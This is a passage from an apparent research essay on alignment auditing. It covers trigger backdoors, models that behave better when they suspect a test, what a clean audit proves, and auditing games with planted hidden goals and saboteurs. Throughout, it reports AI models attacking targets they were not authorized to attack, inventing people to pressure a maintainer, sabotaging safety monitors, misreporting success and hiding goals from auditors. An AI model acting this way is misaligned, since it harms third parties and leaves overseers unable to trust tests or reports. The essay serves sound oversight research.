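The winning method is to train a new model on a sample of the old one's answers. The sample should be much larger than d, so that the new model learns the normal behavior, and much smaller than 1/ε, so that it probably contains none of the altered answers. If d is a billion and ε is one in a trillion, a sample of 30 billion answers has about a 3% chance of including an altered one, and a good learning method would mispredict a new answer at most about 3% of the time. The defender trains several such models and treats an incoming input as the trigger if most of their answers differ from the old model's. The resources this defense needs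 depend on the size of the model, not on how hard the trigger would be to produce.

The defense can fail when the defender's computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a trigger so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but notes that neural networks are already largely opaque. Records of the training process might help, much as the attacker's secret key would make the hidden trigger easy to detect.

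*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the related point that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify that a system will behave well over an unlimited range of inputs, although some restricted systems may still be verifiable.

Even the encouraging half of the result may not apply to a deceptive model, because the game's trigger is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning, including about whether it is still in training. ARC also warns that training a replacement from scratch could run into the same problems that produced the deceptive model.

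## Models that behave differently when tested

The test itself is one kind of trigger that auditors can't avoid producing. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model with this awareness may behave well during tests and worse the rest of the time, perhaps to protect hidden goals or because training rewarded good behavior mostly in situations that looked like tests. An older theory of how testing improves software shows how badly evaluation awareness can distort a measured failure rate.

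### How testing improves software

Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. The answer rests on a model of reliability growth. Suppose flaw i causes a failure rᵢ times an hour on average, and the developer repairs each flaw as soon as it shows up. The flaw survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−rᵢt), so the expected failure rate after t hours is

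r₁e^(−r₁t) + r₂e^(−r₂t) + …

Flaws that show up much more often than once in t hours have almost certainly appeared already, and the developer has removed them. Much rarer flaws probably remain but contribute little. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that show up about once in t hours. In a large program with flaws of every degree of rarity, the sum is close to

K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the total testing time halves the failure rate. Adams had observed this slow improvement in IBM's mainframe operating systems in 1985.

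Suppose every flaw becomes λ times harder to find, perhaps because testers can no longer read the source code. Then t hours of testing are only as effective as t/λ hours were before, so more flaws remain. But each remaining flaw also shows up λ times less often, and the two effects cancel. The testers still see a failure rate of about K/t, and so does an attacker who also lacks the source code. Anderson concluded that in an ideal world secrecy makes no difference in the long run. This result, first set out in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, depends on everyone facing the same λ.

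### When only the testers face λ

A model that misbehaves λ times less often under test breaks that condition. Anderson did not consider this case, so what follows extends that work. The testers have again done the equivalent of t/λ hours of testing, so users face a failure rate of about λK/t. The testers measure a rate of only K/t, because they see one in λ of those failures.

With K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 100, the model fails once per 10,000 hours in tests and once per 100 hours in use. The developer would need a million hours of testing to reduce the failure rate in use to one per 10,000 hours.

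The developer couldn't detect this from the test results, because K/t doesn't contain λ. If one company's model behaves the same everywhere and another's behaves 100 times better in tests, both companies will see failures become rarer at the same pace. Both will also need about t/K hours of testing to find the next failure, so a measure based on the tester's effort would rate the two models as equal.

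If λ rises partway through development, the test results change in a misleading direction. If it goes from 1 to 100 between two versions of a model and nothing else changes, the failure rate in tests drops 100-fold while the failure rate for users stays the same.

Real use also tests the model, and λ does not discount those hours. In the example, the 10,000 hours of tests were worth only 100 hours of real use. If the developer noticed and repaired every failure, another 9,900 hours of use would lower the failure rate for users to one per 10,000 hours, with four or five failures along the way. A popular service reaches that many hours very quickly. A large λ is therefore most dangerous for failures that nobody notices, or that do irreparable harm the first time.

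These calculations rest on Anderson's assumptions that a system has many independent flaws, which are found at random and fixed immediately. Those assumptions fit AI models rather poorly. Many of a model's failures may have one cause, such as a strong tendency to finish the task whatever stands in the way. One round of training might then remove hundreds of failures or none, and the failure rate would not follow K/t. Anderson's example of how brittle a system with related flaws can be is the security processors that protect cash machine PINs. They had attracted little attention for most of their 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many others soon followed.

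Fixes are also less dependable for models than for ordinary software. Correcting a line of code fixes it for both testers and users, but training a model on its test failures may partly teach it to recognize tests, which would raise λ. λ also probably varies by behavior. The same model might be much more careful with other people's passwords when it suspects a test, but exaggerate its successes equally often whether or not it suspects one. Test results alone aren't enough to calculate λ, because it compares them with the model's behavior in use.

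### The fall in misbehavior and the rise in suspicion

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic ran models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program isolated, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. This result looks reassuring, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its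 real-world behavior harder to predict.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% could mean that training improved the model's conduct or that the model got better at recognizing tests. For recognition to explain the whole drop, λ would have to be about 13 times larger for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos 5, which is possible on the available figures. For example, λ would be 25 if the 96% applied to the sandbox tests, the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, and it never suspected one in real use. All the misbehavior in the tests would then come from the other 4% of runs.

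But 25 is an extreme value. A model that considers whether a task might be a test can be far from sure that it is one, and may behave the same either way. It may also suspect tests just as often in real use, in which case λ would be 1 however high the percentage. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models do state during real use that they are in a simulation.

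Their study, which followed an incident in AISI's own testing in July 2026, had the same ambiguity. The researchers gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with an authorized target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded whether the model attacked someone unconnected with the exercise, and analyzed its private reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
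|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
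| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Claude models mentioned the possibility far more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

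GPT-5.5's zero may have another explanation. It mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. If it decides that the outside world is fake and nobody can get hurt, it may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may be too high. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, even if it believed they were simulated.

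OpenAI's results for the same model point the other way. The company tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0% for Astra. In AISI's scenarios, Astra did worse, at 32% against 7% for Sol. The tests differ in more than how recognizable they are as tests, but someone who saw only one set of results would wrongly predict which model did worse in the other.

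### How much suspicion changes behavior

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Mythos 5.2's safety document barely estimates how much awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, λ could be well above 1 or below it.

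*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. Peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7%. It made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it.

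If suspicion had the same fivefold effect in Anthropic's sandbox, and Fable 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of runs there, its 3.1% rate would correspond to about 13% for an unsuspecting model. That is four times the measured rate but a third of Mythos 5's 39%, so better test recognition and better training would both have contributed to Fable 5.2's lower rate. The estimate combines three different tests, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It may also be too low, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected something even without the added line.

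OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests with how they make similar decisions in real use. All six models behaved less safely in the tests. For this kind of behavior, λ was below 1, and the tests overstated how dangerous the models were.

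In a further experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed them a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between behavior in tests and in use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the evaluation's purpose wrongly.

This fits peralice's result better than it first seems to, because the line added in that experiment told the model that its behavior was being examined. Correctly guessing the purpose of a test may matter more than merely suspecting that there is one. AISI's 96% figure concerns guesses about purpose.

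### Separating better training from better recognition

The most direct evidence would be misbehavior rates in real use for successive versions of a model. If training has improved the model's behavior, the rate should fall in real use as well as in tests, but if the model has merely become better at recognizing tests, the rate should fall only in tests. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two rates.

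Such measurements are practical for fairly common behaviors. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. In one session, an agent reported converting a set of tests but had deleted one it could not convert. Two percent of 8,600 is roughly 170 sessions, enough to show clearly if a new version had halved the rate. But reviewers can count only the cases they recognize, and skillful evasion of monitoring is hard to recognize.

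Auditors can instead keep the task the same and vary what the model has reason to believe about the task's purpose, as both peralice and Hsu and Arnesen did. If the rate stays low whatever the model believes, that is good evidence that training lowered it. Auditors can also use tasks that nobody designed as traps. Peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and the model cheated. On tasks built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 had cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, yet peralice judged that the two models exploited weak grading about equally overall. This suggests that Fable 5.2 recognized the tempting tasks as tests, though the evidence comes partly from a single ordinary task.

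Looking only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion is easier but less reliable. Those runs may contain weaker temptations, since an obvious temptation suggests a test. A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Written reasoning may also become less useful for detecting this awareness. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

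Evaluators could also test versions of the model saved throughout training, to see whether misbehavior fell before the model began to suspect tests more often. If misbehavior fell while the model still rarely suspected tests, recognizing tests could hardly be the cause. If it fell only as suspicion rose, evaluators would still need data from real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites evaluation awareness as one reason why testing only the final version is inadequate, and recommends that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

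## What cost to find would mean in an alignment audit

Schechter could ask what it costs to break a program because nearly every large program has flaws, so somebody who spends enough will find one. But a model may have no hidden bad goal, in which case an auditor won't find one however much they spend. Cost to find is therefore what a stated auditor, with stated access, must spend to discover a given misbehavior with a stated probability, on the condition that the model has it.

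### From a single figure to a curve

A statement of cost to find has to specify who is auditing, what access they have, which behavior they are looking for, how severe it is, and how likely they are to discover it. A hypothetical example is "Three of the developer's researchers, with the model's weights and training data, would need 40 hours for an 80% chance of discovering that it puts security holes into some customers' code." An outside team that can only chat with the model might need a year. The same three researchers might discover in ten minutes that the model flatters people. Auditors may also find small lapses long before a serious one, and they can stop much sooner if they accept a 50% chance of discovery instead of 95%.

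*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) uses the same formula for the simplest case as for aggregate risk, but counts the auditor's checks instead of users' queries. If the model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 occasions, the auditor needs about 700 checks for a 50% chance of seeing the behavior, 3,000 for 95% and 4,600 for 99%.

Real curves may level off sooner. Suppose the auditor's methods have only a 60% chance of being able to bring out the behavior at all, and that if they can, each check succeeds one time in 1,000. About 1,800 checks give a 50% chance of detection, but no number of checks gives 80%. Littlewood and colleagues raised this possibility when they asked whether some systems might survive unlimited effort. It is better for an auditor to report the whole curve of detection against spending, because the cost of a 50% chance alone would hide this limit.

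### What a clean audit supports

An auditor who finds a misbehavior knows how much effort it took to find. If the audit uses up its budget and finds nothing, either the model is sound or its faults are too well hidden for this audit. The effort is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use it to tell which is true.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean audit result should change someone's opinion of a model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden bad goal. An audit with a 75% detection probability catches 150 of them. The other 50 pass along with the 800 sound models, so about 6% of the models that pass are bad. An audit with a 10% detection probability catches only 20, so 180 of the 980 models that pass, about 18%, are bad. A clean result from the first audit should therefore lower someone's suspicion from 20% to about 6%, while a clean result from the second should barely lower it.

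In general, if π is the initial probability that the model is bad and d is the detection probability, then

P(bad, given a clean audit) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

The cost of an audit matters only if it raises the probability of detecting misalignment. For an audit that finds nothing to reduce a 20% suspicion to 1%, that probability must be about 96%.

The result also depends on the initial suspicion, on which people like Pope and Yudkowsky disagree greatly. After a clean audit with a detection probability d of 75%, a 1% suspicion falls to about 0.25%, while a 90% suspicion falls only to 69%. If the auditor publishes d, both sides can do their own calculation.

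Repeating an audit helps only if the second one can catch what the first one missed. If an audit has a 75% chance of detecting misalignment, one clean result would reduce a 20% suspicion to about 6%, and a second, independent clean result would reduce it to about 1.5%. If both audits use the same methods and miss the same models, the second clean result would leave the figure at 6%.

The formula assumes that sound models always pass. If 30% of them set off a false alarm, a model that passes the 75% audit still has about an 8% chance of being bad, and only about 38% of flagged models are bad.

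Auditors in other fields have the same difficulty with clean results. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model has an unfair advantage on the published version of a benchmark. The researchers tested what the audit could detect by planting advantages of known size in the data. With 100 source questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less and detected a twenty-point advantage only 4% of the time, so a clean result from an audit that small would be almost worthless.

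Detection probability can also change as systems develop. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes true alignment from audited alignment, which counts only the failures that an audit finds. If an audit finds 10 failures alongside 900 good results, audited alignment is 900/910, or about 99%. If the audit finds only one failure in ten, there are about 100 failures, and true alignment is 90%. This correction requires knowing the detection probability. In the paper's toy model, true alignment falls from 90% to 48% as the system grows, but audited alignment would stay roughly constant if detection worsened at a matching rate.

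### The auditing game

To measure a detection probability, researchers need models with known faults. Usually, one group trains a fault into a model, and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, looks for it.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game of this kind from 2025. The fault involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate. They used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which indicated that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this goal.

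Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it. After an initial period, Anthropic gave them one of the model's odd behaviors to explain. The three teams with access to the training data identified the goal and the list of errors, while the fourth, which lacked that access, failed. One researcher on the fastest team found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes.

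Three successes among four teams are too few to establish a detection probability of 75%. Even if all four teams had the same chance of success, the result would be consistent with a probability anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A clean audit could therefore reduce a 20% suspicion only to 17%, or to less than 0.2%. The teams also had different access, so their results belong on two curves, one with three successes in three attempts and the other with a single failure. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

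The planted documents also made the search easier. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about badly behaved AIs turned up the documents just as well. A developer whose model has gone wrong by accident may have no documents that describe the fault. In addition, 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt contained information about the supposed errors, so anyone who read 125 of them would have had about a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Anthropic attributed this to how it had trained the model, and expected a rate near zero if the documents had been in the model's original training data.

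Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, replaced them with AI agents that can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, which gives a second point on the curve, at greater effort. If the runs had been independent and the right answer easy to recognize, four agents would have reached 43%. But agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and agents that fixate on the same wrong idea add little to one another's work. Another agent, built to look for any concerning behavior, found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

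### AuditBench

One model with one fault can't show how detection varies from fault to fault, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors for *AuditBench*. For example, one model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and a third slightly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy.

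The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. Many of the models then revealed the behavior when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on conversations did so on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained all the models to conceal their behavior, using a weaker and a stronger method.

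The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before naming ten possible behaviors, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a tool, and ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

The success rates can serve directly as detection probabilities in the Bayes calculation. The last column gives the suspicion that would remain if it started at 20% and an audit with that detection probability found nothing.

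| Auditor's tools | Models | Detection probability | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all configurations | Trained on conversations, stronger concealment | 22.2% | 16% |
| Chat only | All | 35.5% | 14% |
| Automated text completion | All | 58.0% | 10% |
| Automated text completion | Trained on documents, weaker concealment | 86.6% | 3% |

The agent and its token budget were the same in every row, so the differences come from the tools and from how the researchers had trained the models. The tool in the last two rows uses a helper model to write many openings, which the target model then continues outside the usual chat format. It was the best tool overall, but on the hardest group of models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers don't know which group a real misaligned model would resemble, so they don't know which row would apply.

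An average success rate also doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. If the chat-only agent had an independent 35.5% chance of finding each behavior on every attempt, it would find almost 99% of the behaviors in ten attempts. If it always found some behaviors and never found the rest, it would still find only 35.5% in ten attempts. The results lie between these extremes. The agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

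Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three causes:

- **Agents neglected useful tools.** When the agent had to write its own text openings, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. On behaviors that the automated version reliably exposed, it succeeded only about 15% of the time.
- **Misleading output drew agents away from better leads.** One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Success with this tool fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone.
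- **Agents saw the evidence but didn't guess what it meant.** One model gave fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the trick.

Access to a tool is therefore a poor guide to how likely an auditor is to detect a problem, unless the auditor can also use the tool well. A better agent might get much more from the same tools, so the percentages describe this agent and could soon be out of date. The benchmark also contains no sound models, and the agent always has to name ten behaviors, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

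### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues came close to fully stating cost to find in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and also included two benign models. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, stopped the crashes by turning off the monitor's detection of misbehavior.

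The auditor was Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and Bowman then had two hours to judge all five models. Bowman put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts. Catching those two therefore depended on a person reading the worst transcripts, which adds to the effort every audit takes.

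Three successes in three attempts are weak evidence of a high detection probability, because an audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The result also covers only saboteurs that make little effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because an auditor might have to compare its average performance across many tasks instead of looking for one incriminating transcript.

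### Should auditors try to raise a score?

Marks (2025) argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that measurements like these could organize the whole field. Researchers who design AI architectures know what they are trying to improve, while alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. Marks proposed that auditing researchers build tools that help auditing agents succeed more often on a standard set of test models. For example, researchers had evaluated latent adversarial training and related methods with a different custom test each time, which made the methods hard to compare. Giving each method to the same auditing agent would show which helped most.

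Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He thought that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can score in advance. For example, nobody could have listed the problems that Darwin's theory would solve before he developed it. In Ngo's view, machine learning researchers already chase numbers without trying to explain how AI systems think, and this is a large part of why alignment is a serious problem. He thought junior researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and that a score designed by someone else would distract them. He argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray.

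Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but had proposed a specific metric and wanted to hear what was wrong with it. Marks also saw no conflict between measurement and understanding, because a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb in 1945.

For anyone who has to interpret a clean audit, Marks has the stronger case, because the Bayes calculation requires a detection probability. A developer who declines to measure it still has to assume a value. Ngo's warning applies more once researchers try to raise that probability. They might raise detection to 75% for planted faults while it stays at 10% for natural ones. A clean audit would then seem to reduce a 20% suspicion to 6%, when the actual reduction was only to 18%.

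Fabien Roger, who works on related problems, doubted that small changes in the score would mean much. He expected most methods to succeed on a given test model either almost always or almost never, so he thought finding faults that current methods miss completely would be more useful than raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. Some AuditBench results later supported this expectation. Chat alone found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while two of the automated tools found it in 15 of 16. But many other results were in between, such as a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, which was found in 17 of 64 runs.

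Both Marks and Roger thought that building good test models was the hard part. Marks estimated that the model for the 2025 auditing game took 8 to 12 person-months, though about 30% of that went into developing a reusable training technique. A similar model might now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, 30 models would take 45 to 90 person-months, and an estimate of 75% based on one audit of each would still have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. AuditBench is much larger because its researchers automated most of the work. Its 16 runs per model make the figures precise for the 14 behaviors it covers, but they can't show how the agent would do on other behaviors.

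### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A detection probability measured on planted faults applies to a new model only if that model's faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. There are two reasons to expect natural faults to be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, fairly interpretable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. The saboteurs at Anthropic and the model in the auditing game had also learned from text that described or expressed their goals, which may have made them more likely to state those goals.

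Current models are also rather bad at hiding information. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who commented on Marks's proposal, pointed out that this makes test models easy to expose by probing their behavior. He did not expect such probing to work on the AI systems that worried him most. If he is right, researchers could get steadily better at exposing models that hide information poorly and still make no progress on the more skilled ones.

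Some natural faults will be easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them. An agent that often exaggerates its successes will also do so in front of an auditor, unless it recognizes the test. Tests with planted faults may therefore underestimate the probability of detecting common, open misbehavior and overestimate the probability of detecting rare or deliberately hidden misbehavior.

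*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* suggests checking this with models already in use. Users discovered that one version of GPT-4o was excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it. Researchers could give an agent that version and see whether it finds the problem without being told. This would test the agent on natural faults with known answers, but only on faults that users had noticed. A model that hides its misbehavior from both users and auditors would never enter the test set.

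More fundamentally, one commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned just because it passed an audit, even if the audit had found the planted fault every time. An advanced model might work out what auditors can't see and hide its misbehavior there. The detection probability would then depend partly on the model's abilities, so no test on a less capable model could establish it.

### A clean result on sabotage

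The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean result with unusually clear limits. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research inside an AI company.

In each test, the model acted as a research assistant and had a chance to do bad work unnoticed. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model was helping to change or replace itself, and whether it worked alone or with a user. In some tests, for instance, the model had to help make AI models less inclined to preserve themselves.

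The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had reasonably justified an imperfect choice. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it prevents the test from measuring how the model would have behaved if it had agreed to help.

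Souly and colleagues list four limits of their study. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody will catch it, or after a trigger they didn't test. Their tests covered a limited set of situations. The models could often tell the tests from real use. And sabotaging safety research is only one way a misaligned model could do harm.

These limits suggest that detection could have failed, but the researchers didn't estimate how often it would. They never ran the same tests on a known saboteur, and they found the judge hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. Anyone applying Bayes' rule to the result has to guess the detection probability, and a guess of 75% leads to a very different conclusion from a guess of 10%.

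UK AISI later extended the tests to 297 scenarios and four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by any of them. By the rule of three, this is fairly good evidence that a model does not sabotage more than about 1% of such tasks at random. It is much weaker evidence that a model is not waiting for better conditions for sabotage.

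A second test in the same study gave the models a task on which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When the history included reasoning about the sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's private reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This test distinguished between models that had all scored zero on the first test. UK AISI does not yet know whether a model that continues another's sabotage is also more likely to start its own.

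## The 2026 incidents that audits had not predicted

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI discovered that Claude models had attacked real systems and people during security exercises. Nobody had asked the models to do this or tried to provoke it. Anthropic audits all its models, so the incidents test how much those audits, and any measure of the effort behind them, could reveal about a model's own misconduct.

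### Exercises that reached real targets

The incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic assessed four of them in September 2026, all from exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they weren't told which systems they were allowed to attack.

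In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data on its assigned target and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down, and stopped when it recognized a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up, but the command to do so didn't work. It eventually broke into a third party's machine.

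UK AISI, by contrast, had given its models internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

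Some of AISI's instructions had mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But the mistake can't explain every case, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where the instructions allowed a proper solution. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

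The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but the model mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in their combined 44 runs. If those five had shared Mythos 5's rate of 21%, the chance that none of the 44 runs would overstep was about 3 in 100,000. Some of the five may just have been less able to get that far.

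### What the audits had reported

When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's safety document described its behavior in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The document also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A month later, Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted. One model can't establish a general pattern, but this case shows that a model can strongly resist outsiders and still commit serious misconduct that no outsider caused.

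Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Earlier safety documents had described milder forms of both, but auditors had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

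The audits also missed the significance of a choice Anthropic made during training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that the task was impossible. The other version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it.

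After the incidents, Anthropic built a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of the impossible tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

### One kind of misconduct, three rates

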